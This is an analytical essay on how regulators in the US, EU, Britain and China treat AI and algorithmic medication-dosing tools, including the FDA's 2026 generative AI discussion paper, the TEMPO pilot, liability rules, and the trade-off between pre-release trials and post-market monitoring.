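People who built these systems had good reason not to wait. Foster and colleagues reported in 2019 that only 21% of adults in a large US diabetes registry met the usual target for average glucose. People with type 1 diabetes already chose their own doses several times a day, often when tired or unwell, with no professional checking them. A home-built loop was also unsupervised, but it was probably better than dosing by hand.

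Self-experiments have also answered questions that other researchers neglected. In 1984 the Australian doctor Barry Marshall drank a culture of the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* to test whether it could cause stomach disease. Within about two weeks, samples of his stomach lining showed inflammation. His experiment worked because the effect was quick and easy to measure. People rarely hear about self-experiments that found nothing, so famous successes make self-experimentation look more productive than it is.

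### How peptides differ

Some people who inject peptides feel that medicine has failed them, perhaps because an injury hasn't healed or a doctor has dismissed their pain. Adults are generally free to take risks with their own bodies. Giving accurate safety information to people who will inject regardless is also reasonable on public health grounds, because refusing to talk to them may send them to worse sources. A chatbot could tell them that nobody knows a safe dose, that the vial may be contaminated, and which symptoms need emergency care.

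But Lewis and Leibrand used insulin from a pharmacy, with a known strength and decades of research behind it. A person with a vial from a website lacks these advantages. *Unregulated Peptide Use in the Age of Biohacking* points out that many peptides carry labels such as "for research use only", which some buyers may treat as a legal formality instead of a warning. The label may also name the wrong substance.

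They could also see the effect of a dose within hours from a glucose reading. No such reading exists for a peptide taken to heal a tendon or slow ageing. In the AMA's *What doctors want patients to know about injectable peptides*, Dr. Tam, a physician, says that most of what doctors know about the newer peptides comes from anecdotal reports of side effects.

Users of the home-built insulin systems could learn from one another's problems because thousands of them ran nearly the same code. Chatbot users have less chance to do this, because the advice usually stays in a private conversation and two people who ask the same question may get different answers. Peptide users do compare experiences online, but as long as nobody knows what was in each vial, they can't tell whether the dose or the batch caused a problem.

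## What regulators require

The purpose a company states for a dosing system mostly determines whether anyone has to test it before the public uses it. An insulin pump needs the regulator's permission, while a chatbot that explains how to inject a peptide may need none.

An app might read a user's blood pressure from a wristband and tell them every few weeks whether to take more or fewer tablets. Innolitics' *Cadence Enters TEMPO* describes the standard routine that doctors already follow under US guidelines. Doctors start people with more severe high blood pressure on one or two common drugs, then adjust the treatment every few weeks until the pressure falls below a target, typically 130/80. Too much of these drugs can make an older person faint and break a hip.

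### When the app is a medical device

In US law, a product, including software, is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect how the body works without acting chemically as a drug does. The FDA works out the intended use from the company's labels, advertising and other statements, and can also consider how the product is designed and sold. An app that adjusts the dose of tablets for high blood pressure treats a disease, so it is a device even if the company calls it educational in its terms of service.

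The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. For most moderate-risk (class II) devices, the company files a *510(k)*, arguing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* counts about 1,450 authorised AI-enabled devices, most of which took this route. A moderate-risk device with no suitable predecessor can use the *De Novo* route, which creates a new category. Class III devices need *premarket approval*, usually with clinical evidence that they are safe and effective.

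The FDA can move a type of device to a lower risk class as experience with it grows. The first hybrid closed-loop insulin system needed premarket approval in 2016. Three years later the FDA authorized Control-IQ through the De Novo pathway, and makers of later pump algorithms have been able to cite it in a 510(k). The blood pressure app has no such history, so its maker would have to discuss the class with the FDA. Once the app was on sale, the company would have to register it, run a quality system and report serious injuries.

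The company first needs trial data, and it may need permission to run the trial. If the device could seriously harm participants, the FDA must approve an *investigational device exemption* and an ethics board must approve the trial before it starts. For a lower-risk device, the ethics board's approval is enough. An app that can double someone's dose without a doctor probably needs both approvals. If the app might also exceed the doses on the drug's label, the company may need separate permission under drug law.

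### The same wristband, sold for wellness

In 2016 Congress excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle, without reference to disease, from the definition of a device. The FDA also leaves other low-risk wellness products alone. It uses *enforcement discretion* for some software that may be a device, meaning that it chooses not to enforce its requirements. Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) gives weight logs and medication reminders as examples. The maker of a medication reminder app therefore doesn't have to apply to the FDA unless the app also changes the dose.

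The FDA has relaxed its rules on wearables that estimate blood pressure. In July 2025 it warned the wearables company WHOOP that its blood pressure feature was an unauthorised device, although WHOOP described it as a wellness feature. Revised guidance from January 2026 allows a wearable to estimate blood pressure or even glucose as a wellness product if it doesn't break the skin, replace an authorised device or guide treatment. Numbers that look like clinical readings need validation. The product may suggest seeing a doctor about an unusual reading, but it may not name a disease.

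Our company could therefore delete the dose advice and advertise the wristband as a way to see how sleep and exercise affect blood pressure. It would no longer need an FDA application or, probably, a trial with the FDA's permission. If it kept the dose advice, removing the word "hypertension" from its advertisements would not be enough, because changing a dose is treatment whatever the company calls it.

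This is a sensible line for a company that sells only a measurement, but the user still has the tablets. If the wristband reads 15 points too high, a man whose true pressure is 125 sees 140 every morning. He can paste a month of readings into a chatbot and ask whether to take another tablet. Together, the wristband and the chatbot in effect do what the original app did, and neither company has had to test the combination.

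Another option is to send the advice to a doctor. Congress also excluded from device rules some software that makes recommendations to health professionals, provided they can review the basis for each recommendation and don't have to rely on it. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* notes that the FDA's January 2026 guidance on *clinical decision support* keeps this test. The FDA used to expect such software to list several options, but under the new guidance it doesn't plan to enforce device rules against otherwise exempt software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

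The exclusion doesn't cover advice to patients or software that analyses a pattern of signals from a sensor. The FDA counts repeated readings, such as continuous glucose readings, as a pattern. The wristband app would probably remain a device even with a doctor in charge. A program could be exempt if the doctor types in three clinic readings and the program shows the guideline behind its answer.

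### Engineering rules for closed loops

If the company replaced the tablets with a pump that infuses the drug, it would have a closed loop, and more technical expectations would apply, set out in the FDA's 2023 guidance on *physiologic closed-loop control*. The guidance doesn't bind manufacturers, but a company that ignores it will need another way to convince the reviewers.

The guidance treats the sensor, the controller, the pump and the patient as one system. A developer should show what happens when the sensor drifts, when the patient responds unusually strongly, and when something outside the loop, such as bleeding during an operation, disturbs the patient's blood pressure. A developer that tests on simulated patients should also show that the simulation is accurate enough for the purpose. Staff need to know when the machine returns control to them, because they may have stopped paying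 attention.

An international standard, *IEC 60601-1-10*, sets out a development process for the same kind of controller. The designer must specify a *fallback mode*, a safe state that the device enters by itself after a fault. An insulin pump, for example, returns to preset rates. The designer also has to describe how quickly and smoothly the controller reaches its target. If a controller is meant to lower blood pressure from 160 to 120 but lowers it to 112 before correcting itself, it has overshot by 8 points, or 20% of the intended change. The acceptable overshoot depends on the patient, so the manufacturer has to justify the limit.

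The instruction-only version of the app would probably fall outside both documents, because the user takes the tablet themselves. I think this is the wrong place for a sharp boundary. The user isn't qualified to check the dose, so a wrong calculation is about as risky as it would be if the app gave the dose itself. The main remaining protection is that the dose changes slowly, which gives the user time to notice dizziness before the next change.

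### Permission to change in advance

A predetermined change control plan lets a company improve a device's algorithm without a new application each time. In the plan, the company describes each planned change, the tests a new version must pass and the ways the change could harm patients. It can't use the plan to give the device a new purpose. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA accepted the first such plans as early as 2020, years before Congress gave it explicit authority to do so.

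These plans can cover an algorithm that keeps learning. The FDA's guidance allows updates that the software installs automatically, and versions that differ between sites or patients, but the company has to define the limits and tests beforehand. A plan might allow the blood pressure app to re-estimate how strongly each user responds to a drug, within a stated range, but never to add a second drug. It would not cover an algorithm that can rewrite its policy in any way that earns more reward, because nobody could describe the changes in advance.

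Frequent updates also give dangerous versions more chances to pass the tests. Suppose the company retrains the app every month, and the test has a 5% chance of passing a version that is dangerously worse. If every new version were dangerously worse, the chance that at least one passed within two years would be 71%. That assumption is pessimistic, but the company would still need a quick way to restore the previous version. It would also need new test cases for each version, as with chatbots tuned to an AI grader.

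### The August 2026 discussion paper

Generative AI makes all of this harder, because the user can type anything and the answer may differ each time. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The FDA presented it as part of the Trump administration's effort to bring AI products to market faster (FDA, 2026). The paper has no legal force, and it states that it doesn't propose any change of policy or settle whether the FDA has the legal authority to do what the paper discusses.

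The paper would judge risk by how independently the software acts and by how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk. Advice on adjusting background insulin ranks high, even though the software only provides information. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat without a doctor ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke without one. (Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies get devices through FDA review.)

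On this scale the blood pressure app directs action, and a wrong answer could put its user in hospital. Changing the wording couldn't lower the app's position much. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that advice can count as directive without words like "should", and that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. The FDA would also consider how a conversation is likely to develop, since a chat that begins with general facts about salt can end with a recommended dose. It would count both missed emergencies and unnecessary hospital referrals as errors.

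The FDA bases its approach to testing on how doctors are examined. No exam covers every patient a doctor will meet, so examiners test a range of skills and then watch the doctor at work. The paper lists ten skills for software, including recognising an emergency, staying within its purpose when a user tries to manipulate it, adjusting doses for weight and kidney function, and giving consistent answers when someone rephrases a question. The company would test the finished product, not only the language model inside it. Graders, including AI graders, should be independent of both the company and the model's developer.

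The next step would be confirmation in conditions closer to real care. The least demanding option is to run the software on old cases. In *shadow deployment*, the software runs alongside current care but nobody sees its answers. Other options are to use actors as patients or have doctors judge real cases. The most demanding option is a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial, and the FDA doesn't expect every device to need one. Covington points out that the paper doesn't specify how much testing each level of risk would require, which is what a developer most needs to know.

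When a question has no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the software with a panel of experts or with a *median clinician*, one in the middle of the range. Comparing it with a median clinician is reasonable in that patients see ordinary doctors, not ideal ones, but software can match doctors' average error rate and still be much more dangerous for some patients. Suppose doctors and an app each make two dangerous errors per 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have kidney disease. If the doctors' errors are scattered but the app's all affect people with kidney disease, the app would endanger one in ten of them and still match the median clinician. The FDA does propose testing subgroups, but a sample with only a few kidney patients could easily miss this problem.

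In the paper, the FDA asks whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device if its maker monitors it more closely after release. The maker might regularly repeat the original tests, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, or look for signs that performance is drifting. The FDA also asks whether a second AI could do some of this monitoring.

Many of these products run on a language model owned by another company, which may change it without asking the device maker. The FDA suggests that model developers could file confidential information about their models, including promises to give notice of updates. Filing would be voluntary, and the device maker would still have to prove that its product works. Hall Render adds that change control plans are awkward for generative AI because many of its changes are hard to specify in advance.

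Rick Abramson, who leads the FDA's digital health centre, has said the goal is formal guidance. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance came years later, so new guidance may also take a while. Meanwhile, the FDA decides case by case. Innolitics reports that in December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, a product in which a language model handles the conversation but a fixed protocol operates underneath, with a clinician supervising. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Both reports could be right if UpDoc has clearance but isn't yet on sale.

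### What doctors and industry asked for

More than 500 comments had arrived by the time RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, published its article *GenAI*. Nearly everyone wants rules that depend on risk. The AMA, which represents doctors, has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports innovation, a position that a business lobby could also endorse. They disagree about what should count as high risk and who has to prove what.

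The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two measures of risk, but only as a guide to what evidence a company should collect, not as a new set of device classes. The Chamber also objects to the word "competency", which might suggest that software has general, human-like ability, and prefers tests of specific tasks. I agree on this point, because a patient would learn less from a pass in "clinical knowledge" than from a count of how often the app doubles the wrong person's dose.

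The Chamber also warns that sharp boundaries between categories would encourage companies to design products to avoid stricter categories instead of to reduce risks. The wellness policy already shows how that can happen. The Chamber's request that the FDA not presume patient-facing software to be riskier is harder to accept in full, because a patient is less likely than a doctor to recognise a bad dose. But the Chamber also distinguishes between information for a future appointment and a recommendation to change a medicine immediately, and by that standard the blood pressure app would rank near the top for risk.

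ATA Action, a telehealth lobby, wants manufacturers to be accountable for their products and supports change control plans (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). It also wants sandboxes that federal and state authorities run together, which could at least prevent a state from approving what the FDA forbids. Doctors' groups have asked for more proof in advance, as the American College of Physicians did when it opposed Utah's automatic renewals.

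Innolitics, a consultancy, argues for the opposite order. It says a study before launch tests one version on one group of people, and paying for it can bankrupt a company that has no sales yet. Monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted, and it continues for as long as the product is on sale. Innolitics has clients who would benefit from lighter review, but its argument should still be judged on its merits. The FDA has already begun to try a similar approach.

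### Devices in use before authorisation

The FDA's TEMPO pilot lets selected companies offer digital devices to patients before the FDA has authorised them for that use. It works alongside ACCESS, a Medicare programme that pays for managing chronic conditions, including high blood pressure, diabetes, long-term pain and depression. The FDA expects to admit up to about ten US manufacturers in each of four clinical areas, according to *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*.

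In the TEMPO pilot, a company asks the FDA not to enforce particular rules against it. The request can cover premarket authorisation, the permission normally needed for a study, informed consent and review by an ethics board. FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) mentions the first two as examples of requirements the agency will not enforce, so it is unclear whether any company has been excused from the others. The same page states that the FDA has not evaluated whether the devices are effective for the uses in the pilot.

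The TEMPO pilot covers only devices that accompany outpatient treatment supervised by a clinician and don't pose a potential for serious risk. Companies must collect data on how patients fare, and the FDA suggests they report on harms and progress about every six months. It expects them to apply for authorisation eventually. Outside the Medicare programme, the ordinary rules still apply. When the pilot was announced, ArentFox Schiff's *Staying on TEMPO* observed that the FDA had not defined serious risk or specified how much evidence a company needs to join.

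By 21 August the FDA had admitted four companies, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot*. Dexcom's product combines glucose readings with AI-generated advice. SonderMind and Limbic offer software for depression and anxiety, and Limbic's delivers therapy through an AI voice. The fourth, Cadence, makes HypertensionOS, which closely resembles our blood pressure app.

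HypertensionOS helps clinicians start and adjust blood pressure drugs. Cadence describes it as "clinician-supervised" and "protocol-bound", and it acts only if the patient meets preset criteria and passes fixed safety checks. These restrictions make the pilot much easier to defend. How much protection the supervision adds depends on whether a clinician approves each change or reviews it later, and "clinician-supervised" could mean either.

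Cadence also cites research in which its patients had a 70% relative increase in blood pressure control. If 30% of patients had their pressure under control before, 51% would afterwards. But this result is for Cadence's care as a whole, including daily monitoring and human staff, so it can't show how much the software contributes. The pilot's data could have the same weakness, because TEMPO's list of what companies should provide includes performance goals and a statistical plan but not a randomised comparison.

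In January 2026, the federal research agency ARPA-H announced ADVOCATE, a programme to fund the development of an AI agent that would look after people with heart failure and could adjust their treatment. The programme also calls for a second AI to supervise the first. ARPA-H wants the agent to obtain FDA authorisation, which requires more proof at the point of entry than TEMPO does. The supervising AI will need its own tests, because a supervisor trained on similar data may overlook the same mistakes.

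### Europe, Britain and China

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, a device that treats a patient largely according to its own measurements belongs in class III, the highest risk class. A closed-loop insulin system is therefore class III in Europe, whereas its algorithm can be class II in the United States. A *notified body*, an independent organisation designated by a government, reviews the evidence before sale, and class III devices generally need a clinical investigation.

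If our app only tells the user how many tablets to take, a different rule applies. Software that informs treatment decisions is in class IIa by default, class IIb if an error could cause a serious deterioration in health, and class III if an error could cause death or irreversible harm. European law also excludes software for lifestyle and well-being, so developers there may also be tempted to reword their claims to avoid the device rules. However, the rules do cover some products with no medical purpose. For example, a headset that stimulates the brain electrically to improve a healthy person's concentration is regulated as a device in the highest class.

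The EU's AI Act adds duties for developers of AI that needs this kind of outside review as a medical device. They must manage risks, check the quality of their training data, keep logs, and design the system so that people can oversee and stop it. The Act doesn't require a person to approve every dose, so a closed-loop system can comply. As with the American change plans, a system may keep learning after release if the developer set out the changes at the first assessment.

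The EU has postponed these high-risk duties until December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The device regulation already applies, so European patients still have some protection during the delay.

Britain's medical device rules are still based on older European law. They put some software that advises on treatment in the lowest risk class, which lets its maker certify it without outside review. The government plans to move much of this software into higher classes. The British regulator also runs a sandbox called AI Airlock, mainly for companies and officials to work out how to test difficult products and what evidence those products need. Unlike Utah's sandbox, it doesn't let companies prescribe without a licence.

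China has the clearest ban. Its 2022 rules for online medical care forbid the use of AI to generate prescriptions automatically and require the treating doctor to write them. They also forbid AI from replacing the doctor during the consultation. Separate device rules put AI software that assists medical decisions in the highest class if the algorithm is not yet well established. Under the online care rules, a clinic could use an app to help a doctor interpret blood pressure readings, but Nolla's acne service would be illegal once the doctor stopped writing the prescriptions. The ban prevents the worst kind of unchecked prescribing, but it also prevents anyone from finding out whether a machine could safely renew a routine prescription. Requiring a doctor may not add much protection if that doctor signs 300 AI drafts a day.

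### What falls between the rules

General chatbots are the largest gap. OpenAI says ChatGPT Health supports medical care and is not meant for diagnosis or treatment. A court or the FDA could also consider how the product works, but the company's stated purpose still matters a lot. The August paper doesn't settle the matter, because its ideas apply only to software that already counts as a device. Covington lists this as the first question the FDA left open. A small company's app that adjusts one drug within strict limits may currently face more regulation than a chatbot that will discuss any drug at any dose.

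Device law also has little power over people who experiment on themselves, because it regulates those who make and sell devices, and someone who builds an insulin loop for her own use isn't selling anything. The FDA can warn people about the danger, as it did in 2019. Going further would mean policing what adults do at home, and in the case of insulin, it might have stopped work that helped many people.

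The law on unapproved substances is stronger, at least as written. A seller who advertises a peptide for human use is selling an unapproved drug, even if the label reads "for research use only". To prove that a product is meant for human use, the FDA looks for signs such as dosing instructions. AI makes this evidence harder to find, because the seller doesn't have to provide instructions if customers can get them from a chatbot. The seller can then claim to supply laboratories, and the chatbot's developer can point out that it sold no drug.

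Another problem in the United States is that states license the people who practise medicine, while the FDA regulates products. Software that prescribes is a product that practises medicine, so it concerns both. Utah can suspend its own licensing rules but not federal law, and FDA clearance alone would not entitle the software to prescribe there. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would let an AI count as a prescriber if both the state allowed it and the FDA had authorised the product.

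### Who pays when the dose is wrong

When a doctor prescribes a harmful dose, the patient can sue for malpractice and must show that a competent doctor would have acted differently. If the blood pressure app chose the dose, the patient would probably sue its maker, and the outcome could depend on how the app reached the market. The US Supreme Court held in 2008 that federal premarket approval blocks most state lawsuits over a device's safety. It had ruled in 1996 that 510(k) clearance, which is based on a device's similarity to an older product, generally doesn't. A maker therefore has much more protection from these lawsuits if its device has premarket approval.

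This has some logic, since the first company had to prove more. A company in TEMPO has no authorisation for its use in the pilot, so it would find it hard to claim that protection. Patients may still struggle to win, because they would need to show that the app caused the injury and the company holds most of the records. A warning in the terms of service may also shift some of the blame to the user.

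Digital Health Insights raises the question of how the FDA's comparison with an average clinician would fit with liability. A good average score shouldn't excuse a particular dose that any competent doctor would have recognised as dangerous. But one bad outcome doesn't prove the software was defective, because patients also faint under the care of good doctors.

The EU has made it easier for patients to claim compensation for injuries caused by these systems. Its new product liability directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Patients don't have to prove that the company was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and in some complex cases can presume that a product was defective or caused the injury. But patients can claim only after they have been hurt and know whom to blame, so liability can't do much about harms that develop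 too slowly for anyone to notice.

### Testing first, or releasing and watching

Supporters of early release are right that a trial before launch can't find every problem and that delay can cause harm. Only about one in four Americans with high blood pressure has it under control, so if the app works, each year without it means strokes it could have prevented.

But ordinary monitoring can miss even common harms. Suppose that 2% of people who take blood pressure drugs have a serious fall each year. The people who choose the app are healthier than average, and only 1.6% of them would fall without it. If the app raises that to 2%, its maker will count 1,000 falls among 50,000 users, the number it expected, even though the app caused 200 of them. More reports would not reveal the problem, because the company is comparing its users with a less healthy group.

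A trial of 1,000 people before launch would probably also miss the increase in falls, since the expected numbers would be about ten falls with the app and eight without. The state or the company could instead stagger the release and use a lottery to decide who gets the app first. With 25,000 people in each group, the expected numbers would be 500 falls with the app and 400 without, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Some people would wait a year for the app, but any staged release makes some people wait. Participants would also have to know that they were in an experiment and agree to it.

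Monitoring helps only if someone has the power and the will to act on the results. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, on the condition that its maker run another trial. That trial found no benefit in 2019, but the FDA did not withdraw the approval until 2023. A company already selling a product has little reason to hurry a trial that might end its sales. TEMPO would be safer if each company had to agree in advance to a fixed end date and to what result would automatically stop the pilot.

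Some tests should always come before release, because they cost little and look for foreseeable failures. Developers don't need 50,000 users to find out what the blood pressure app does when the wristband is loose, when the user has kidney disease, or when two updates arrive at once. After those tests, release with a randomised comparison is a reasonable way to study an approved drug with a capped dose, if the harms appear quickly and doctors can reverse them. It is a poor way to study embryo selection or a gene edit, because nobody can undo the harm by the time monitoring finds it.
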